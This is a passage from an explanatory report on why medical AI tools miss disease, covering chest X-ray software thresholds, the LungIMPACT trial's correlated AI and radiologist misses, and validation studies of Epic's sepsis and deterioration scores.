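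Manufacturers usually set the threshold, and they have a good reason not to set it too low, because a lower threshold raises more alerts. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, applied various thresholds to a year of X-rays from a Munich university hospital to see how often the AI would raise an alert. They checked its accuracy on 400 of the images that an expert had read. At the default threshold, the software caught 13 of 16 nodules in outpatients and raised a nodule alert on 27% of outpatient X-rays. A much lower threshold caught 15 of the 16 but raised alerts on 65%. With so few nodules, the difference in detection was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. The effect was clearer for fluid around the lung, where a lower threshold raised sensitivity in outpatients from 47% to 87% and the alert rate from 11%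 to 44%.

Chest X-ray software marks some tumours as normal because the manufacturer has accepted these misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Few hospitals would tolerate a nodule alert on two X-rays out of three, because staff would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

Other misses may start in the training data. A network needs many thousands of labelled images, but few datasets contain labels from experts (Peng 2025, *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*). Developers often use a language program to label each image from its old radiology report. If the radiologist missed a tumour, the X-ray is labelled "normal", and training pushes the network towards a low score for similar images. The Welsh X-rays that radiologists had reported as showing no abnormality are the kind that would be mislabelled this way. Such errors would make the software tend to miss the same tumours that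 doctors miss, which is a particular problem for a hospital that relies on a doctor's review.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. AuntMinnie's *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?* describes X-Raydar, a free chest X-ray program. X-Raydar's average AUC was 0.92 against labels taken from reports, but 0.86 on 1,427 X-rays labelled by three radiologists. A network that had partly learned to imitate reports, including their mistakes, would be expected to show such a gap. However, the two sets contained different images, so the second may have been harder. The 412 labelling errors in Storey and colleagues' trial are more recent evidence that language programs still misread reports. Those errors affected the trial's scoring, not the training of its software, but a developer who labelled training images by the same method would pass such errors on to the network.

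### Other hospitals and other patients

Software can also fail because the X-rays at a new hospital differ from those in its training set. The machines may produce images with different contrast, or the patients may be older or have more scarring from smoking and industrial dust. Samsung's software was trained on 17,210 X-rays from a single South Korean hospital, about a fifth of which showed a cancerous nodule. Maiter and colleagues suggest that this narrow training helps explain its poor results in Sheffield.

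The explanation fits the false alarms well, since 70% of them involved the software marking normal anatomy. It fits the misses less well, because the software found 61% of cancers in Sheffield, within the range of 51% to 79% from earlier tests on images from South Korea, Germany and the United States. Its trouble with large masses seems to result more from what the developers had trained it to find than from where the patients lived.

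X-Raydar's AUC fell to 0.84 on MIMIC-CXR, an outside dataset of about 252,000 X-rays, which suggests some loss of accuracy on unfamiliar images. By contrast, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same error rate at two English trusts with different mixes of X-ray machines. The software wrongly marked 0.79% of all X-rays as normal at one trust and 0.76% at the other. But its developer, Behold.ai, had used images from both trusts in training and had set a separate threshold for each from about 1,000 local X-rays. A hospital that installs a product with factory settings can't assume the same result. Nash and colleagues add that accuracy may drift after installation, for instance when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines.

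Detection can also differ between groups of patients in the same hospital. In Munich, the AI at its default threshold detected fluid around the lung in 76% of the inpatients who had it, but only 47% of the outpatients. Outpatients probably have smaller amounts of fluid, which are harder to see. Outpatients whose X-rays are wrongly marked as normal also go home, where nobody will examine them again the next morning.

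Much less is known about differences between ethnic groups. Nash and colleagues write that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. The 2023 Sheffield paper cites research showing that AI can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, so the images must differ in ways that a network can use. The comparison of seven devices could not have settled the question, because 79% of its patients were white and, if cancer was equally common in every group, only about 15 of the 72 visible tumours were in the other patients.

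### Letting AI report normal X-rays alone

The main argument for letting AI sign off the lowest-scoring X-rays by itself is that it would save time. Plesner estimates that this could cut the number of chest X-rays the Danish hospitals' staff have to report by more than 20%, with fewer clinically relevant errors than in the existing reports. An earlier study by the same group had supported the idea, with the software flagging 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023).

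Supporters add that the present system isn't safe either. An X-ray that waits a month for a report may show a tumour, and it could be read sooner if radiologists had fewer normal X-rays to report. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that a long run of normal images may cause radiologists to stop searching too early and miss abnormalities. Nash and colleagues, who favour a cautious introduction, ask that the software do no worse than the professional standard for human reporters, which seems fairer than requiring it to make no mistakes.

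They also see risks for the radiologists. If radiologists read only the abnormal and doubtful images, their work gets harder and more tiring, and those who seldom see a healthy chest may become less sure of what one looks like. Trainees would lose practice at recognising normal X-rays, which some consider harder than spotting disease. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed AI that reports by itself.

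Showing that the arrangement is safe is harder. Smith and colleagues, several of whom worked for Behold.ai, followed its software for six weeks at the two English trusts. The software reported low-scoring X-rays as normal, and a radiologist audited each one, nearly always within a day. For the analysis, the researchers set the thresholds so that 20% of the 4,654 X-rays, or 930, counted as normal. The auditors found something in 36 of these, mostly minor issues such as old rib fractures and badly framed images, and judged none clinically significant.

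Finding no serious misses in 930 X-rays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.32%, or one in 310. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n X-rays is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3 ÷ n. The rate in Storey and colleagues' much larger trial was 0.25%. At that rate, a sample of 930 X-rays marked normal would contain no serious misses about one time in ten. The two studies used different software and different definitions of a serious miss, but their results don't conflict.

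By the same formula, a stricter standard would need a much larger study. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the AI's "normal" reports contains a serious miss, researchers would have to check 30,000 of them and find no serious misses. If the software calls 20% of X-rays normal, they would have to collect 150,000 X-rays, and more if they found even one serious miss. Breast screening researchers already work on this scale. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 mammograms from 17 years at one site to work out where to set a threshold for ruling out cancer.

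Measuring how often AI misses tumours requires even more X-rays, because tumours are only a small part of what a chest X-ray can show. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that LungIMPACT analysed 93,326 X-rays and included 558 patients with lung cancer. Software that missed 1% of those cancers would miss five or six, and at 2% it would miss about 11. Chance could easily produce that difference. Researchers would also need to follow the patients for a year or more, because a radiologist who re-reads the "normal" X-rays may miss the same tumours as the AI.

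## How often radiologists catch the tumours that AI marks normal

Woznitza and colleagues set up LungIMPACT to test whether lung cancer is diagnosed sooner when AI moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. For each patient later found to have lung cancer, they also recorded whether the AI and the human reader had marked the X-ray normal. Few studies have counted how often human readers catch what the AI misses, and these records make that possible.

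The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five NHS trusts in England and covered adults whose GPs had requested a chest X-ray. The researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients. The software, qXR, processed every image. On about half of weekdays, chosen at random, it also notified the department of any X-ray it flagged as possibly abnormal, so that someone could report it at once. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. The radiologists and specially trained radiographers who reported the X-rays could see the AI's marks on both kinds of day.

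Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Diagnosis took 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the cancers were at similar stages. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza told NIHR UCLH BRC. England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans took place that soon. In an earlier, smaller trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

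### The four groups of cancers

After the trial, the researchers pooled both arms and sorted the 558 patients with lung cancer into four groups.

| AI result | Human report | Patients | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The AI called 55 of the 558 cancer patients' X-rays normal, or about 10%. Reporters also called 33 of those 55 normal (60%) and caught the other 22. With so few cases, the true share of repeated misses could plausibly be from 47% to 72%. When the AI flagged something, reporters called only 53 of 503 X-rays normal (10.5%). Reporters were almost six times as likely to call a cancer patient's X-ray normal if the AI also called it normal.

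Across all 558 patients, the reporters called 86 X-rays normal, or 15.4%. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have called about 15.4% of the AI's 55 misses normal as well:

expected joint misses = 55 × 86 ÷ 558 ≈ 8.5

The actual number was 33, almost four times as many.

Even 33 is probably too low. Follow-up ended on 5 June 2025, 156 days after the last X-rays. Half the patients with known cancers in the "both normal" group waited at least 177 days for their diagnosis, so some people X-rayed late in 2024 were probably diagnosed after follow-up ended. Most of those uncounted cancers would be in the groups with a normal human report, where diagnosis took longest.

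### Why correlated errors weaken a second check

A second reader is useful only for the cases that the first reader gets wrong. If the AI misses 10% of cancers and the reporter misses 15%, both would miss 1.5% if their errors were independent. In LungIMPACT, both missed 5.9%.

A radiologist and a neural network can both miss the same hard case, such as a faint tumour behind a rib. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than independent errors would predict. Eckhardt and Lee had published a theoretical explanation a year earlier, which was that some inputs are harder than others, and programs with nothing else in common fail on them.

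Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often the doctor and the AI are wrong about the same cases before adopting a tool. They write about language models, but the same calculation applies to imaging AI. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. They suggest that a hospital might reject any tool with a ratio above 1.2. The ratio in LungIMPACT was 3.9, but that figure covers only patients with cancer, and the proposed audit would record each doctor's opinion before revealing the AI's.

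Correlated errors do have one advantage, which is that fewer abnormalities go unreported when AI reports normal X-rays alone. If nobody had read the 55 X-rays that the AI called normal, patients would have lost 22 abnormal reports, compared with about 46 if the errors had been independent. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. When AI rules patients out before a radiologist sees them, the combined accuracy is higher if the AI's and the radiologist's scores are more closely correlated on cancers. In their data from Stockholm's breast screening programme, software that ruled out half of the healthy mammograms would have lowered a radiologist's sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast density group. The loss is small because the radiologist would have missed most of the same cancers.

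### Shared difficulty or automation bias

The reporters may have missed so many of the cancers that the AI missed because the tumours were hard for anyone to see. Or they may have searched less carefully because the AI had marked nothing, which would be automation bias. LungIMPACT can't separate these explanations, because the reporters had the AI's output in both arms.

A fairly small number of invisible tumours would be enough to explain the overlap. Suppose that *h* of the 558 tumours left no trace on the X-ray, so that both the AI and the reporter always called the image normal, and that their errors on all the other tumours were independent. Then:

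33 − *h* = (55 − *h*) × (86 − *h*) ÷ (558 − *h*)

The solution is about 30, or 5% of the cancers. Other evidence suggests that more lung cancers than this are invisible on an X-ray. In the 2023 Sheffield study, 12 of 92 cancers (13%) could not be seen even in hindsight. LungIMPACT's reviewers also found nothing to act on in the X-rays of 57 patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, even though they were looking again because the AI and the report had disagreed.

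Doctors missed many lung cancers before they had AI. In *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021) studied 2,129 patients in Leeds who were diagnosed between 2008 and 2015 and had an X-ray in the year before their diagnosis. The first X-ray report was negative for 17.7% of them. In *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021) pooled five studies and found a similar miss rate of 19%. Comparing these rates with the 15.4% in LungIMPACT can't show whether having the AI helped, because the definitions differ. The Leeds study counted a report as negative even if it described an abnormality, as long as it didn't recommend further investigation. Only 6.9% of the reports described no abnormality at all.

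Evidence from breast screening suggests that radiologists and AI can make the same errors even when the radiologists don't see the AI's output. Mastrianni and colleagues ran AI on mammograms from Atlanta and Stockholm that radiologists had already read. Among patients with cancer, the correlation between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's scores was 0.40 in Atlanta and 0.67 in Stockholm, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among healthy patients, it was below 0.1 in both cities. The same coefficient, calculated from the four groups in LungIMPACT, is 0.41. These measures are rough, partly because the Stockholm radiologists recorded only a yes or a no, but they show that an overlap of this size can occur without automation bias, because radiologists and AI find the same cases difficult.

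A study from Greater Manchester allows a rough check for automation bias in LungIMPACT. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,282 lung cancers whose X-rays human reports had called abnormal in 2020 to 2022. Annalise was later run on those X-rays and failed to flag 53 of the cancers (4.1%). In LungIMPACT, human reports called the X-rays abnormal for 472 of the cancers, and the AI had failed to flag 22 of these (4.7%). If the LungIMPACT reporters had often deferred to the AI, they would have called some X-rays normal that they would otherwise have reported as abnormal, and the group of 22 would be smaller than expected. The two percentages are close, so there is no sign that deference shrank the group.

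However, this check would miss a moderate effect, because the two studies used different software and the Manchester figure depends on which findings count as a flag. When a longer list of findings counted, Annalise failed to flag only 2.7%. If qXR misses more tumours than Annalise, the LungIMPACT figure could hide some deference by radiologists to the AI.

There is also evidence that seeing another reader's answer can create an overlap by itself. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after a doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. The concern in radiology is the reverse, that the doctor conforms to the AI. To measure that, researchers would have to hide the AI's output from some of the readers.

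The label "abnormal" also doesn't show that the tumour was spotted. The researchers, who chose this analysis after the trial, counted an X-ray as abnormal if it had any finding, even one unrelated to cancer, such as an enlarged heart. In *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer*, the AI classed 92.6% of lung cancer patients' X-rays as abnormal, but also 43.0% of all X-rays requested by GPs. Some of the 503 flagged cancers in LungIMPACT may therefore have been flagged for something else while the AI overlooked the tumour, so the AI probably missed more than 55 tumours. Human reports classed as abnormal, including the 22 counted here as catches, may also have described something other than the tumour. Those 22 patients had a median wait of only 50 days, though, which suggests that doctors followed up most of them promptly.

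### Findings the AI missed

Woznitza and colleagues also asked experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers to review X-rays on which the AI and the human report differed on at least one finding. There were 28,261 of these, 30.3% of the total, and the experts reviewed 26,505. They found something to act on in 4,994, including 672 with suspected lung cancer. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

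The sensitivity for each type of finding is based on the reviewers' judgements. The last two columns of the table cover patients whose finding the reviewers confirmed and who were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

| Finding | AI's sensitivity | Cancer patients: AI marked the finding | Cancer patients: AI missed the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity (an abnormally white area) | 0.85 | 247 | 9 |
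| Nodule | 0.79 | 65 | 20 |
| Hilar enlargement | 0.52 | 13 | 33 |
| Mediastinal widening | 0.29 | 2 | 17 |

The AI did worst at the hilum and in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds the heart and the great vessels. It missed the enlargement in 33 of 46 cancer patients with a confirmed enlarged hilum. The absence of an AI mark is therefore little reassurance to a radiologist who sees a prominent hilum, as Dr A did in the Medical Protection Society's case.

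The AI could miss one finding and still flag the X-ray as abnormal. It marked an opacity in 354 of the 387 lung cancer patients whose X-rays the experts reviewed, so most of those images had a flag, even if it was mislabelled or in the wrong place.

The sensitivities of 0.52 and 0.29 apply only to the X-rays that the experts reviewed, which, as in Storey and colleagues' trial, were those on which the AI and the human report disagreed. The count therefore left out findings that both had missed, which makes the AI look better than it is, and findings that both had spotted, which makes it look worse. The size of each effect is unknown, so the two figures could be too high or too low for chest X-rays in general.

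### Flags that reporters overruled

In 53 patients with lung cancer, the AI flagged the X-ray but the human reporter called it normal. In another 33, both missed the cancer. The 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both called abnormal. Across all the patients with cancer, the AI called 55 X-rays normal, while reporters, who have the final say, called 86 normal. Arjun Nair, one of the investigators, told NIHR UCLH BRC that the 53 cases interest the team most because they could show how to spot such cancers earlier and how to train reporters.

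Not all 53 cases were mistakes by the reporter. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few in which the review showed a definite error. In others, the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the tumour, and the reporter may have been right to dismiss it. Reporters also have good reason to doubt the flags. Experts rejected 28,133 of the 42,108 findings the AI marked in the reviewed X-rays, or two in three. A department that ordered a CT scan for every flag would scan many healthy people.

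Some rejected flags still carried useful information. The experts judged 5,783 of the AI's nodule marks to be false, but 150 lung cancer diagnoses followed in that group, a rate of 2.6% compared with 1.5% among all the reviewed X-rays. Some of these tumours may have been visible as a mass or an opacity, in which case the AI correctly marked an abnormality but got its type wrong. The researchers suggest combining the AI's findings with the patient's underlying risk, which would give a flag more weight in a 70-year-old smoker than in a healthy 30-year-old.

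The harm from the longer wait is harder to measure. In Leeds, patients with a negative first X-ray waited a median of 204 days for their diagnosis, compared with 43 days after a positive one. Yet Bradley and colleagues found that slightly more of them had early-stage cancer (33.5% against 29.0%), and their survival was no shorter. This comparison is misleading because large, advanced tumours are easier to see and cause more obvious symptoms, so doctors find them quickly. Among patients who waited more than six weeks for a diagnosis, 64.3% of those with a negative X-ray had late-stage cancer, compared with 54.8% of those with a positive one. This difference is consistent with harm from delay, but the missed cancers may also have been faster-growing.

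Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, asked staff at the five LungIMPACT sites how they regarded the software. In 34 interviews, 11 before installation and 23 afterwards, staff mostly described the AI as a second pair of eyes. One consultant radiologist hoped it would pick up things he might "walk past" after a phone call interrupted his reading. Official advice, however, relies on the radiologist to check the AI, and someone who thinks of the software mainly as a safety net may not be looking for what it misses.

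Staff also complained that the AI flagged too much and had no information about the patient. "Your tool is just saying there's a blob there," one consultant said. Even so, radiographers tended to go along with flags they suspected were false, because they would be responsible if they dismissed one that turned out to be right. This fear of blame does not similarly prompt them to question an X-ray that the AI left unmarked.

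This caution seems at odds with the 53 overruled flags. But the interviews ended in January 2024, eleven months before the trial's last X-rays, and reporters may have become more willing to dismiss flags as they saw more false ones. Stavropoulou and colleagues also relied on staff's accounts of their work and did not watch them read X-rays. Some interviewees worried especially about trainees. A radiologist who has worked with AI from the start may never have learned to trust their own reading enough to overrule the AI.

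## Sepsis and deterioration scores in hospital use

LungIMPACT could compare the AI's results with a human report on every X-ray. There is no such report for low ward scores, so researchers compare the scores with what later happened to the patient, and use the orders in the record to work out when a doctor became worried.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save the patient's life, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before the staff do.

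### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model, a logistic regression like the Deterioration Index, scored each patient from 0 to 100. The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

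The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%). By these figures, only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. The model flagged 183 septic patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, or 7% of all septic patients.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the Michigan study with two others and got an AUC of 0.65. The hospitals' AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all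 below Epic's range.

Simpler checklists were sometimes better at catching sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review describes a comparison of data from 2019 and 2020 in which Epic's model was more accurate at its highest scores but missed a larger share of true cases and gave later warnings.

### Accuracy before doctors suspect sepsis

A sepsis alert adds little if the doctor has already started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how the original model performed before treatment began. They used data from 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

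A patient meets the formal definition of sepsis only when several abnormal results are in the record, but doctors often act sooner. In 84.8% of the septic stays, they had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen) before the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues calculated the AUC from each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs.

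| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | not reported | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model flagged one in five of the patients who had it or would develop it.

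The score can look accurate because it partly reflects what the doctor has already done. Suppose a doctor sees a confused, feverish patient at noon, suspects an infection, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so the score rises above the threshold at the next calculation, at 12:20. At 12:55 a laboratory result completes the formal definition of sepsis. A study that includes every score before 12:55 counts this as 35 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. In the Michigan data, doctors who ordered antibiotics typically did so 55 minutes before the patient met the definition.

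If the doctor suspects nothing, the record contains none of these orders, and the score is more likely to stay low. When it does, the software and the doctor miss the same patient. In LungIMPACT, both could have missed the same tumours simply because some are hard to see, whereas here the doctor's failure to suspect a problem can itself lower the score.

Part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects thinner records early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on file when treatment began and 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. To separate this from the effect of relying on doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction was therefore hard even without the orders, and the larger drop in Epic's model would be expected if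 it relied on them. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published good results for patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic as saying that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Sepsis alerts in many hospitals may therefore still come from the version that performed poorly in Michigan.

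Three large studies published in 2026 tested the new version. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a retrained version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the factory version on 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. The figures below all use Sepsis-3, a common research definition.

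| Study | AUC | Alert threshold | Septic patients missed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 14 to 37 | 40% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 9 | 18% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 25 | 38% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients in Wong and colleagues' study. But the share of patients the new version misses depends heavily on the alert threshold. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

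The new version also seems to depend less on what the doctor already suspects. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC slipped to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff. Lactate was also most often the first order in Kamran and colleagues' data, so it may be the best sign of when a doctor begins to worry.

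These AUCs are still a poor guide to how well the model works on a ward. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. It is easy to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle, and many such comparisons raise the AUC. Among patients admitted to the hospital, the AUC was 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the usual way of testing sepsis scores can overstate their accuracy. Researchers usually count one score per patient, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole visit. Half of the patients without sepsis in their study left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm, whereas the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis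 in the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones for a while after the first. Muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that looks false, and the muting then blocks the alerts that would have come as they got worse.

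Even a correct alert may come late. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the median warning came two hours before sepsis began, by the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met that definition. Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis probably suspect it sooner than a busy doctor would, but the gap suggests that developers have trained these models to predict a moment later than the one when doctors would want to start treatment.

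### How a failing patient gets a low score

The simplest cause is missing data. Epic recommends discarding the revised model's scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic patients in the four health systems studied, with the highest share in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model gave advance warning of about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%. Many of these patients were probably so obviously ill on arrival that staff needed no alert.

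Software also has to fill in missing values. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model defaulted to room air if the record didn't say how a patient was receiving oxygen. A blood oxygen level of 94% is fairly reassuring in someone on room air but worrying in someone who needs a high flow of oxygen to reach it. If a nurse starts the oxygen and charts it an hour later, the model can underestimate how ill the patient is during that hour.

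Old values cause a similar problem. If a score updates every 15 minutes but a nurse last took the patient's blood pressure four hours ago, the 16 scores since then may all use that reading, even though they look current. Before the death that HSIB investigated, ward staff couldn't get a blood pressure reading, and software that kept using the last successful one would have missed the change. A model may also respond too weakly even when its data are complete and recent, and researchers have tested for this with artificial vital signs.

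A model can also underrate a dangerous condition because doctors treat it well. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that this care made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but sending these patients home because of it would have denied them the care that kept them alive.

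The researchers noticed the problem because that model produced rules a person could read. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't check what else it had learned. Deterioration scores are open to the same error. If ward staff always respond quickly to a pattern of symptoms and so keep those patients out of intensive care, few patients with that pattern will deteriorate in the training data. The size of this effect is hard to measure because no hospital would withhold treatment to find out.

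Some models are trained to predict a poor substitute for what their developers want to know. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that chose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict medical costs, which are easier to measure. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would have raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so testing only those predictions would have missed the bias.

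Ward scores also rely on proxies for how sick a patient is. The Epic Deterioration Index predicts events such as a transfer to intensive care, which happens only if a doctor asks for it and a bed is free. These studies apply Sepsis-3 in a way that counts a patient as septic only if someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore did not count septic patients who never received treatment as sepsis cases. If the doctor and the model both missed such a patient, the study counted the low score as correct.

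The same gap limits checks for bias. Wong and colleagues, and Tuttle and colleagues, found no large differences in accuracy between racial groups. But if doctors in a hospital were slower to suspect sepsis in Black patients, some of those patients' cases would not be counted, and the check could not detect the omission. Tuttle and colleagues did find a large difference by age. At the same threshold, the model caught 67% of cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in patients under 34, though the second figure is uncertain because the younger group had just 54 cases. The model ranked patients better in the younger group, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.75 in the oldest, but it gave nearly all the young patients scores below the threshold.

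Finally, ward scores can drift after installation, as X-ray software can. The cause may be new kinds of patients, a change in how staff keep records, or the alerts themselves. If a warning leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows a high score followed by no deterioration, and a model retrained on that record would learn to give similar patients lower scores. The error can also go the other way. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look right. They doubt that this affected their results much, because the number of sepsis cases didn't rise after the new model came into use. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift week by week and found none, but their study lasted less than six months.

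### The Deterioration Index and simpler scores

Independent tests of the Epic Deterioration Index have come closer to Epic's own figures than tests of its sepsis model did. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies with 542,983 patients and got an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's data. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.63, in a small group of COVID-19 patients, to 0.85.

A hospital choosing a score also needs to know whether a simpler one would do as well. NHS England already requires ambulance services and acute hospitals to use NEWS2, as *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* notes. The largest head-to-head study, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient died on the ward or went from there to intensive care. The table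 shows four of the scores, each at a high-risk threshold chosen to give about the same specificity as a NEWS score of 7.

| Score | Type | AUC | Deteriorating patients missed | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 3,982 (24%) | 11 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 5,455 (33%) | 8 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 7,726 (46%) | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 8,766 (53%) | 0 hours |

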